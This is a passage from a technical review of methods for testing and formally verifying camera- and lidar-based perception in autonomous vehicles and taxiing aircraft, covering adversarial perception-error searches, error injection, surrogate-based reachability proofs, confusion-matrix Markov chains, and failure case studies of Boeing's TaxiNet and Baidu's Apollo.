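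Even a perfect sampler would only give the probability of a crash under the error model, which may differ greatly from the probability with the real detector. If a crash takes 20 misses in a row and the real chance of each miss is 2% instead of the model's 1%, a crash is about a million times more likely than the model predicts. The model's 78% score measures how well it ranks obstacles, so it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities are right.

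The model accounts for misses that persist from frame to frame only as far as the 14 variables capture them, so it can greatly underestimate the chance of a long run of misses. It also can't produce false detections, because every record it learned from starts with a real obstacle.

The figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore not a credible crash rate for a real car. The learned proposal is more useful because it shows engineers where the system depends most on its detector. It leaves the detection rate at 98% to 99.9% when the cars are far apart and lowers it as they approach the distance at which a failure to brake would cause a crash.

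### Errors that score well and still cause a crash

A search can also look for the mildest perception errors that make a planner fail. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) score the perceived scenes ŷ against the true scenes y with a standard perception metric m. They search for the ŷ with the highest score m(ŷ, y) for which the vehicle still breaks a driving rule, such as avoiding collisions.

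Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in CARLA. One computes a path by optimisation, and the other follows a set path and adjusts its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the gap to the car ahead. A tracker between the detector and the planner smooths the detections over time. They also built an error model of BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar, and tuned the system until 100 random draws from that model caused no collision in any of the five scenarios.

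The search then had three stages:

1. Hide each vehicle from the planner for a whole run, and keep the vehicles whose absence causes a collision.
2. Shorten the period for which the vehicle is hidden, by repeated halving, as long as the collision still happens.
3. Restore some of the missing detections with small errors in position and orientation. Keep each change that raises the score and still leads to a collision.

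The table shows the results for a metric that combines the nuScenes detection score with a penalty for the longest unbroken miss.

| Planner and scenario | Missed detections after stage 2 | After stage 3 | Mean position error after stage 3 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver model, following a car | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 |
| Driver model, following an overtaking car | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 |
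| Optimisation, overtaking | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 |
| Optimisation, right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 |
| Optimisation, left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 |

On the left turn, a single missed detection and position errors averaging 12 cm were enough to cause a failure. Most of the errors found scored better than 99% of BEVFusion's results on real recordings, so a developer who relied on the score would have rated this perception excellent. The errors clustered around moments when the car was close to another vehicle. Some misled the tracker by shifting the detected position a little further each time.

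The other vehicles followed fixed paths and could not brake or swerve to avoid the car. Sadeghi and colleagues found that this made little difference in their scenarios, but it would matter more in dense traffic.

### Errors that occur together

The error models described so far treat each object separately. Real detectors make mistakes that involve several objects at once, such as reporting a whole row of parked cars as facing the wrong way or reporting one car twice at different distances. EMPERROR, the model by Hanselmann and colleagues, uses a transformer, a type of neural network that relates every item in a set to every other. It takes a map and all the objects in a scene as input, and it has 128 extra slots in which false detections can appear. Changing the values of its hidden variables produces different but plausible sets of errors for the same scene.

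Hanselmann and colleagues trained versions of EMPERROR to imitate three camera-based detectors on nuScenes. The gap in precision between each version and the detector it imitated was 15% to 32% smaller than the gap for the best of the simpler models. Removing the slots for false detections made the gap about a third larger for the one detector they tried this on.

The planner in this study is a neural network trained to imitate human drivers. It takes the detections as input and plans the next three seconds. Because every part of the chain is differentiable, the search can use gradients to adjust the hidden variables so that the planned path moves closer to another object. It takes up to 100 of these steps. Each variable must stay within κ standard deviations of its mean, which excludes errors that are very unlikely under the model. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the planned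 path hits something.

| Detector imitated | Real detections | Model, no search | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The first two columns are close, which suggests that EMPERROR affects the planner much as the real detectors do. The largest relative increase is the 85% mentioned earlier, from 3.36% to 6.20%.

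These collisions are hypothetical, however, because the planner makes one plan from one set of detections, and the test checks whether that plan would hit anything. A moving vehicle would receive new detections a fraction of a second later and could correct the plan, unless the error persisted. EMPERROR represents errors that occur together within a scene, but not errors that persist across frames.

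### Injecting chosen errors

An engineer can also insert errors by hand, without using data. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) changed the information passing from perception to control in six ways. The simulated car had to cross a one-way street on which five other vehicles had right of way. Its simple controller predicted the gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of one.

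Nascimento and colleagues tested 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, with about 50 runs each, rather than using a guided search. They compared these 9,661 runs with 8,695 runs that had no injected errors. About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision, so an odds ratio of 5 means a collision was roughly five times as likely.

| Injected error | Odds ratio for a collision |
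|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.52 |
| Vehicle that doesn't exist | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Distances scaled up or down | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

False detections of vehicles more than doubled the odds of a collision, so an error model that can't produce them leaves out a real cause. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by about seven, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. A delay of about 0.6 s tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.3 s did not change them significantly.

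With an error probability of 1% or 5%, collisions were no more common than without errors. At 50%, the odds of a collision were 8.5 times as high as without errors. The low-probability results don't show that rare errors are harmless, because in half of the combinations a single random draw at the start determined whether the error was present for the whole run or not at all. At 1%, nearly all of those runs therefore contained no error.

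The same detail casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that these lasting errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle by 1.73 m, from 8.62 m. Across the five probabilities, only about 18% of the runs would have contained an error. Even if the distance had fallen to zero in all of those runs, the average would have dropped by less than 1.6 m, so something other than the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, since collisions did not increase at the lowest probabilities, but they come from one junction and one controller.

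### Would a real detector make these errors?

The main objection to all these methods, as to the search by Sharifi and colleagues, is that they may produce errors that no real detector would make. Fixing the planner to handle such errors could waste effort or make the vehicle brake for no reason.

Under Sadeghi and colleagues' error model, the errors they found have a higher likelihood than 95% to 99% of the detector's results on real recordings. But nearly all the detections in these runs are correct or almost correct, so a high likelihood is expected, and it doesn't show how often the few mistakes would come at a moment when they cause a collision. When Sadeghi and colleagues changed the errors slightly at random, many of the collisions disappeared while the perception scores stayed high, so each dangerous combination of errors is surrounded by harmless ones. There may still be a great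 many dangerous combinations, and they acknowledge that they can't calculate the total probability.

They also defend the search as a way to find bugs, like feeding random inputs to a program until it fails. An error that exposes a flaw in the tracker is worth knowing about even if its probability is unknown. This argument is convincing as long as nobody treats the number of crashes found as a measure of risk.

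The errors in Hanselmann and colleagues' successful attacks were similar in size to the real detector's errors on the same recordings, or smaller. The search therefore did not rely on absurdly large errors, but small errors can still form a combination that the detector would never produce.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle instead of modelling a particular detector. They treat the amount of noise as the most that a safety specification would allow, so any sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Along the road, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 m at 50 m.

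Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks from Torc Robotics in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in. In the same tests with random noise, a simple driver model crashed in 40.1% of runs, but the commercial planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 runs. They then tried two search methods. The first, adaptive stress testing, trained an agent to choose the noise. The second trained a generative model on noise sequences, kept the 30% of sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, retrained on those and repeated.

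| Method | Runs | Collision rate | Average log-probability of the noise in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2,000 | 0% | None |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Generative model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions, but they followed similar patterns and required noise that was much less likely to occur. In four of the nine collisions that the generative model found, the truck reached a point where it could not have braked hard enough to avoid a crash. Warner and colleagues classify the other five as planner failures. None of the planners in these studies has a safety proof, so a collision may result from weak planning as much as from dangerous perception errors.

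The specification limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. The noise model draws a new error at each time step, independently of the previous one. At 20 estimates a second, there is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ under this model that every estimate in a given second is at least one standard deviation too far away. A badly calibrated sensor could produce such estimates continuously and still have a typical error within the specified standard deviation. The noise is therefore an upper limit only for sensors whose errors don't persist. Warner and colleagues did not test how well their results carry over to real trucks.

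Engineers can corrupt the sensor data and run the real network on it, so they don't have to invent the detector's errors. Tian, Ding and colleagues did this with Baidu's Apollo platform, which combines camera and lidar, in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). They modelled 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults, and used an evolutionary search to vary the settings of each fault in 100 scenarios. A violation counted only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Tilting the lidar caused violations in an average of 95 scenarios, compared with 0.6 for tilting the camera.

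This approach requires simulated images and lidar readings again, and it relies on assumptions about sensor faults instead of the detector's errors. Assumptions about faults are easier to check, because an engineer can reproduce a fault on a real vehicle. Tian and colleagues covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved and tilted the lidar, and shone a bright light at the sensors. Depending on the fault, 60% to 92% of the selected violations recurred on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

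## What can formal verification prove about the same systems?

A search tests one simulated drive at a time, but a proof has to cover every drive and every image the camera could produce. For the braking car, the proof might need a statement such as "whenever the obstacle is 38 m ahead, the network reports a distance between 36 and 40 m". Proving that statement would require a mathematical description of all the images it covers, with every colour of obstacle, every height of the sun and every smear on the lens. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

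Every proof about a camera-based loop replaces the camera with a model. The model can be a small network that generates images, a geometric description of how the image changes as the camera moves, or a table of how often the perception network makes each mistake.

### Bounding a network's output over a set of inputs

A camera surrogate is a small generative model that produces an image from a state and a few latent variables, which are extra numbers that change how the image looks. Connecting the surrogate to the perception network gives one larger network with only a handful of inputs. A verification tool can then calculate limits on this network's output for a whole range of inputs.

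A typical unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If the inputs x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then a total of 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, and the unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The verification tool calculates these bounds for every unit, layer by layer.

The resulting limits always contain the true output, but they can be loose. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, two units both output x, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a tool that treats the two units separately allows anything from −1 to 1. Better tools track how each unit depends on the original inputs. They can also split the inputs into smaller ranges. With x between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5. A proof that uses loose limits is still valid, but loose limits can prevent the tool from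 finding a proof because it can't rule out a collision that would never happen.

To cover a whole drive, the usual method is forward reachability:

1. Divide the possible states into cells, such as all distances from 38.4 to 39 m combined with all speeds from 20.1 to 20.4 m/s.
2. For each starting cell, bound the commands the controller could give for any state in the cell and any permitted values of the latent variables.
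3. Use the physics to bound the next state, and mark every cell that those bounds overlap.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until the time limit, or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If no marked cell is unsafe, every run from the starting cells is safe. Backward reachability starts from the unsafe cells and keeps adding any cell that might lead into the set, so the cells it never adds are safe. Chakraborty and Bansal's backward calculation used single grid points, so it could miss a misread image between two points. Using limits that hold over whole cells avoids this problem.

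### A generated runway

Katz and colleagues introduced this use of camera surrogates for the taxiing aircraft. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to tell them from the training images. The perception network works on greyscale images of only 8 × 16 pixels, and the tool could handle only simple kinds of network, so they trained a simpler generator to copy the GAN's output.

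The analysis divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into 128 × 128 cells and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle for each. It proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, the aircraft also reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

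Both results hold for every image the generator can produce, however the image changes from one step to the next. The proof therefore covers both persistent and intermittent errors, without needing to assume that errors are independent from frame to frame.

The generator may still be unable to produce some images that the real camera would. Katz and colleagues measured this by finding the closest image within the generator's range to each training image. The generator they used for the proof matched the training images much more closely than a simplified one, which had learned only the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. They also found that extreme values of the latent variables often produced images with visible flaws, so they excluded the outer fifth of each variable's range from the proof.

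This check compares the generator only with its own training images. A side marking like the one that led the aircraft off the runway in Chakraborty and Bansal's study is covered only if the generator learned to draw it. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

### Emergency braking, cell by cell

Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, applied the method to a car approaching a stationary vehicle. They divided distances of 0 to 60 m and speeds of 0 to 30 m/s into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. A surrogate generates 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. One part of the driving network estimates the distance, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking force 20 times a second. The braking controller was trained by reinforcement learning and has no proof of its own.

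Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they followed the loop one control cycle at a time, even with the car nearly stationary and 60 m from the obstacle. A car at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 cm per cycle, which can take it just into the next 60 cm cell. The method then treats the car as if it could be anywhere in that cell. After enough cycles, the cells marked as reachable extend to the obstacle, even though the car itself would never reach it.

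Their remedy, called unrolling, joins several cycles into one large network, so the method rounds up to whole cells less often. Analysing two cycles at a time proved 384 cells safe, and analysing three proved 2,669. Simulated runs found failures in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Larger networks took too long to analyse. In the taxiing problem, going from one cycle to two shrank the final region from 383 cells to 240, but raised the computing time from 51 hours to 3,955.

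Running the braking controller at 5 cycles a second instead of 20 made it slightly worse but much easier to verify. Simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells, because the car responds more slowly. But the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each cycle and the rounding matters less.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled every cell of the original 20-cycle problem. They first looked for failures by sampling thousands of runs in each cell. They then tried forward analysis on the remaining cells, with tighter limits and smaller cells where needed. For cells still open, they ran the forward calculation up to an intermediate moment and worked backwards from a collision to show that none of the states at that moment could lead to one. This combination settled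 3,774 of the 6,536 cells they verified, and unrolling settled three.

| Images | Study | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | Unclear |
| Greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues report that the earlier study took 374 GPU-hours (hours of work on one graphics processor), but Cai and colleagues give that figure for a controller running at 10 cycles a second. A falsified cell contains at least one failing run and may also contain safe states.

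### How much of the braking result depends on the camera?

The model's physics alone determines the outcome for most of this grid. The car slows at 7.93 m/s² under full braking and at 2.53 m/s² when the controller applies no brakes. By the stopping-distance formula v²/2b, the car cannot avoid a collision from about 32% of the grid, and it stops in time from about 38% even if the controller never brakes. The camera can affect the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so.

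Roughly 3,800 of the 6,536 verified cells would therefore be safe with the camera switched off, which is more than the 2,669 cells verified earlier. Similarly, most of the 3,464 falsified cells result from the limits of the brakes, not mistakes by the network.

The greyscale surrogate also covers very little variation in appearance. During training, its four latent variables followed a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values within 0.01 of zero. All four would fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws. At any given distance, the images covered by the proof are therefore probably almost identical.

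For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a world model, a network that learns to predict what a sensor will record. Its only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so an engineer can state which conditions the proof covers. They trained it on frames from 150 simulated drives in one town. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.82 against new frames, compared with 0.49 for the earlier colour GAN. The greyscale GAN used for the complete result scored 0.45, although its training images may have come from different scenes.

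Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided colour cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. In ten GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original type and size. The larger network's average distance error was 0.17 m, less than half the simpler network's 0.38 m. An engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may therefore have to accept larger perception errors.

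### Geometry in place of a generated image

For some scenes, an engineer can derive the image from the positions of the camera and the objects. In a pinhole camera, an object of width W at distance d appears fW/d pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 m wide appears 20 pixels wide at 37.5 m and 19 pixels wide at 39.5 m. At these distances, a one-pixel error in the measured width shifts the distance estimate by 2 m, or two fifths of the braking car's budget.

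In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) build a complete image model this way for flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. The model projects each corner of the object onto the sensor, works out which pixels lie inside the outline and returns a black-and-white image. Its parameters come from the camera's specification and the object's dimensions, so it needs no training. The researchers use the model to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, and to prove a limit on the network's error.

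The bound on perception error is proved for cases where the whole object is in view and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Views from clearly different positions must also produce different images, which excludes some orientations of symmetrical objects. A controller such as the measurement-robust one of Dean and colleagues needs a proved bound like this, and would otherwise have to rely on measured errors. Santa Cruz and colleagues found that the network's estimates from real camera images of a traffic sign agreed with the bound. The method does not cover the braking car's obstacle, a parked car, because parked cars are not flat and have no standard shape.

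Estornell and colleagues use geometry to analyse the whole loop. An engineer divides the scene into objects and specifies how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes. For a range of states, the method calculates the darkest and brightest values each pixel could take, then passes these limits through the control network and the physics. They tested it on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-part swinging arm, all controlled by learned networks that received colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. Calculating the pixel limits for one full-size image of the arm took 26 seconds.

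The method produced useful limits on the state for several steps ahead, but the limits widened with each step. For the arm, they were also looser with 100 × 100 images than with smaller ones. Estornell and colleagues suggest that larger images may be harder to bound, or that the network trained on them may behave less predictably. These rules hold exactly in a simulator that draws a few simple shapes, but not on a street, where one object can cast a shadow on another or reflect the sun into the lens.

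### Turning a table of mistakes into a Markov chain

The camera model can also leave out images. An engineer runs the perception network on labelled images and counts how often it gives each answer for each true state. These counts form a table called a confusion matrix, with one row for each true state. Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each answer in that state.

Combining these probabilities with the controller and the physics gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

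P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over every estimate y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

Here α(s, y) is the probability of estimate y in state s, g is the controller and f is the physics.

Suppose a taxiing aircraft can be at the centre of the runway, at the side or off it. The network answers "centre" or "side". These counts are invented:

| Light | True position | Answers "centre" | Answers "side" |
|---|---|---|---|
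| Bright | Centre | 95 | 5 |
| Bright | Side | 10 | 90 |
| Dark | Centre | 80 | 20 |
| Dark | Side | 40 | 60 |

When the answer is "side", the controller steers across the runway, which brings an aircraft at the side back to the centre but takes a centred one to the side. When the answer is "centre", the controller steers straight ahead, which keeps a centred aircraft centred but lets one at the side drift off the runway. An aircraft that has left the runway stays off.

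In bright light, an aircraft that starts at the centre leaves the runway within two steps only if the network makes a mistake at both, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. In the dark, the probability is 0.20 × 0.40 = 8%. The same calculation over 20 steps gives 8.7% in bright light and 75% in the dark. If the engineer merges the bright and dark counts into one table, the result is 42%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

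Watson and colleagues did this for Boeing's TaxiNet, whose heading estimates are much less accurate on dark images than on bright ones. They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and added an error state for an aircraft more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. They calculated the probability of reaching the error state over two 20-step periods. The figures below are for the worst start that still gives the aircraft at least a 90% chance of being near the centreline and pointing roughly along it.

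| Light in the two periods | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Merged table | 30.7% |

The calculation uses only TaxiNet's outputs, so the network's size (24 layers) made no difference. A laptop took about 80 seconds to summarise both kinds of period, after which combining them in any order took almost no time. Even if nobody knows the order in advance, Watson and colleagues can prove that the probability of failure is at most 1 − (1 − 0.306)^k for k periods from suitable starting conditions. This limit is loose, reaching 84% after five periods. They advise caution with all these probabilities because the model of the aircraft is coarse.

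The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, so it treats mistakes made in the same state and lighting as independent. Separate tables for bright and dark account for mistakes that persist because darkness persists, but not for those caused by a patch of glare that hides the centreline for two seconds. The chain can then make a failure look far rarer than it is, as with the braking car's missed frames.

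### How reliable are the probabilities in the table?

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why a confusion matrix can make a system look safer than it is. The first is that the counts come from a limited number of images. In the runway example, 5 mistakes in 100 images are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, and 10 in 100 with a rate from 4.9% to 17.6% (95% confidence intervals). The probability of leaving the runway over 20 steps in bright light could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 30%.

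The second reason is that the mistake rate can vary within a single state of the model. Suppose one state covers all distances from 30 to 60 m, and the network detects the obstacle in 99% of images at the near end but 81% at the far end. An average of 90% is too optimistic for a car that spends most of its time at the far end.

Cleaveland and colleagues replace each single probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both problems. They use a fitted curve to estimate how detection changes within each state. A model checker, a program that analyses every possible behaviour of such a model, then calculates the lowest probability of safety the intervals allow. They prove that, with high confidence, this figure is no higher than the true probability. In simulated emergency braking with the detector YOLO11, their models were conservative, unlike simpler ones.

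These intervals describe only the conditions in which the engineer collected the images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a check for a new environment. They build a similar interval model, collect estimates and true states in the new environment, and calculate for each cell the probability that its new error rates lie within the model's intervals. The median of these probabilities is the confidence that the old model still applies.

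Peper and colleagues tried this on a simulated vehicle that knew its own position exactly but had only noisy estimates of the waypoint it had to reach. In four sets of runs under the original conditions, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. It was zero in ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates. The test was fairly easy, since the added error was large enough to cut the success rate from 100% to about 50% or less. They left out smaller errors because they could not be certain whether the model still applied.

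The median can also hide errors in the cells that matter most. If low sun made the braking car's estimates inaccurate only between 33 and 38 m, most cells would still match and the confidence could remain high. The lowest value over all cells would reveal the problem. Peper and colleagues call this the more conservative choice, but they found it too sensitive to cells with little data.

Allowing for so much uncertainty also weakens the result. Under the original conditions, every simulated run reached the waypoint, but the model guaranteed only a 58% probability of success.

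### Proof and search compared

| Method | Images | What it can establish | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation search | Full simulator images | A particular run fails | The simulator is realistic |
| Camera surrogate | 8 × 16 to 32 × 32 pixels | Every run from a cell is safe | The surrogate can produce every relevant image |
| Geometric model | Up to 100 × 100 pixels | Limits on the error, or on the state a few steps ahead | The scene follows the geometric rules |
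| Error-rate model | Any size, analysed beforehand | A limit on the probability of failure | The measured rates apply on every step |

Sampling and proof can be compared directly on the greyscale braking benchmark, because every cell is now known to be either safe or unsafe. Random sampling by Cai and colleagues had already found 3,463 of the 3,464 unsafe cells, so most of the 1,043 GPU-hours in the later study by Akinwande and colleagues went on showing that the other cells were safe. The first 80% of the grid took 160 GPU-hours, and the rest took about 880.

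Sampling did so well partly because the problem is small. It has two state variables and four latent variables with tiny ranges, and each cell had 5,000 runs. The same number of runs would leave large gaps in a road scene with 20 parameters. A proof would also be harder there, because each added state variable multiplies the number of cells, as in Chakraborty and Bansal's grids. Error-rate models avoid analysing the images, but they also need more cells as state variables are added, and enough labelled images for each cell.

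It is practical to search for failures first, since finding them takes little computation, and to attempt a proof only where the search finds none. An undecided cell is not evidence of a failure, because the limits may be too loose.

A failure is also easier for an engineer to check than a proof of safety. If the braking car crashes with surrogate images, the engineer can rerun the same approach in a full simulator and see whether it still crashes. No single test can check a proof of safety this way, because the image that would break it may be one that the surrogate cannot produce. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, and that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They trained and tested their world models only on simulated frames.

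## Which failures have the searches found, and what caused them?

Fremont and colleagues found failures in TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system, traced them to perception, and repaired them. Searches on complete driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware have mostly found failures in planning, probably in part because of what those searches vary.

### TaxiNet on a simulated runway

Boeing's engineers gave a team at Berkeley the network without describing its training images, so the team didn't know in advance where the network might be weak. After drawing its first conclusions, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The figures below come from that copy.

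The search varied six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Sideways offset | Up to 8 m either side of the centreline |
| Heading | Up to 30 degrees either way |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Each run lasted 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of it and then had to stay there. The aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly drawn runs, and it left the runway in 9.1% of them.

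That makes about 1,800 failures. Because there were only six parameters, Fremont and colleagues could look for causes by plotting the robustness value against each one, and three problems stood out.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed to follow the centreline in the early morning. Fremont and colleagues attribute the failures to dim light.

A runway intersection could account for most of the 9.1% of runs in which the aircraft left the runway. Aircraft that started 1,350 to 1,500 m along the runway tended to veer off it completely, and these starts made up about 7.5% of the runs. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing hides both the centreline and the edge markings.

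TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The cause appears to be the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Brightness was not the problem, because the network did very well at noon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, which would explain why the network did better at 2 pm under dark clouds.

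To test the shadow explanation, Fremont and colleagues fixed the aircraft's starting position, kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day. They ran this test with X-Plane's shadows on and again with them off. The results fluctuated strongly in the afternoon when shadows were on, and these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This is stronger evidence than they have for the other two causes, because they changed only the suspected cause between the two runs. They inferred the causes of the early-morning and intersection failures from where the failures clustered and what the images looked like.

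Some runs failed even at good times of day and away from the intersection, for example when the aircraft started at a steep angle or far from the centreline. The researchers initially included a tyre mark on the runway in the search, but removed it because it had almost no effect.

### Replacing the network's estimates with the truth

None of these explanations rules out a fault in the steering controller, which might have failed even with accurate estimates. Fremont and colleagues ruled out that possibility with the substitution described earlier. When the controller received the true offset and heading, every counterexample met the requirement. A better controller might still have coped with the bad estimates.

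The substitution shows that none of these failures would have happened without the network's errors, but the controller may not have been as tolerant of errors as it could have been. In the driving tests by Miao and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the controller even with the same networks.

The choice of scenarios also made a clean result more likely, because Fremont and colleagues set the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within ten seconds. If they had allowed starts 20 m from it, some runs would probably have failed even with perfect perception, as the braking car does when its obstacle first appears at 30 m.

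### Repairing the network

Fremont and colleagues then tried six ways of retraining the network. For the first three, they trained a new network from scratch on as many images as the original had used. For the other three, they further trained the first of these new networks with 20% more images of a chosen kind.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Original network | 55% |
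| New set, drawn at random from the search's scenario | 82% |
| New set, spread evenly with a Halton sequence | 83% |
| New set, with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% |
| Random set plus 20% more random images | 85% |
| Random set plus 20% from the failures a cross-entropy search had found | 82% |
| Random set plus 20% from the intersection | 73% |

Training on the random set made performance consistent across the day and for each cloud type, although its images weren't chosen because they caused failures. It also cut the share of runs that left the runway from 9.1% to 3.9%, and training on the evenly spread set cut it to 0.6%. Part of the gain may have come from training and testing on the same scenario, since the original network was trained on images from elsewhere. All of these tests used one simulated runway.

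The failures at the intersection were harder to fix. Before the retraining that reached 86%, Fremont and colleagues raised the share of images taken 1,200 to 1,600 m along the runway from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed by several metres. Over the rest of the runway, the network did worse than the other two new networks.

The attempt that fell to 73% shows that the obvious repair, collecting images of the failure and training on them, can make a network worse overall. Adding intersection images did this, while adding the same number of random images improved the network. The network trained on the extra intersection images probably lost accuracy elsewhere, as the 86% network did. An engineer who retested only the intersection might have missed this, so a retrained network has to go through the whole search again.

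Even the best version of TaxiNet failed in 14% of runs. Fremont and colleagues say this is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy.

### What Apollo failed to see

A full driving system has more places where a failure can start. Between perception and control, a prediction module forecasts where other road users will go, and a planning module chooses a path and speed. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario, and that its output affects what the sensors read next. This makes it hard to tell which output first went wrong. They screened 2,000 search results from the past decade and found only 15 papers on debugging such systems.

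SimsV, the tool from *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, was used to search for perception errors in Apollo 7.0 and check whether they caused harm. It ran 1,200 simulations on a copy of one street in California. The paper reports 11 with bad outcomes, but the categories it lists (eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four trips that ended in the wrong place) add up to 13. The researchers assigned the causes by hand, using recordings of what Apollo had detected.

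In one collision, the car turned left into a deer that its camera and lidar never detected during the crossing. The car did not collide when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer, so the crash depended on the kind of object in the road.

Another collision came from intermittent detection. For the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames. During one gap, it dropped the earlier detections and planned a new path that didn't account for the pedestrian. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, which was too late. The braking car, by contrast, would avoid a collision despite such gaps if it kept braking after its first detection.

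In the four trips that ended in the wrong place, Apollo's perception detected a pedestrian late, only at close range. The car slowed down in time, but its planner then made it follow the pedestrian instead of waiting, and it ended up in the wrong lane or, once, against the pavement. In the unnecessary stop, Apollo braked for an obstacle that did not exist.

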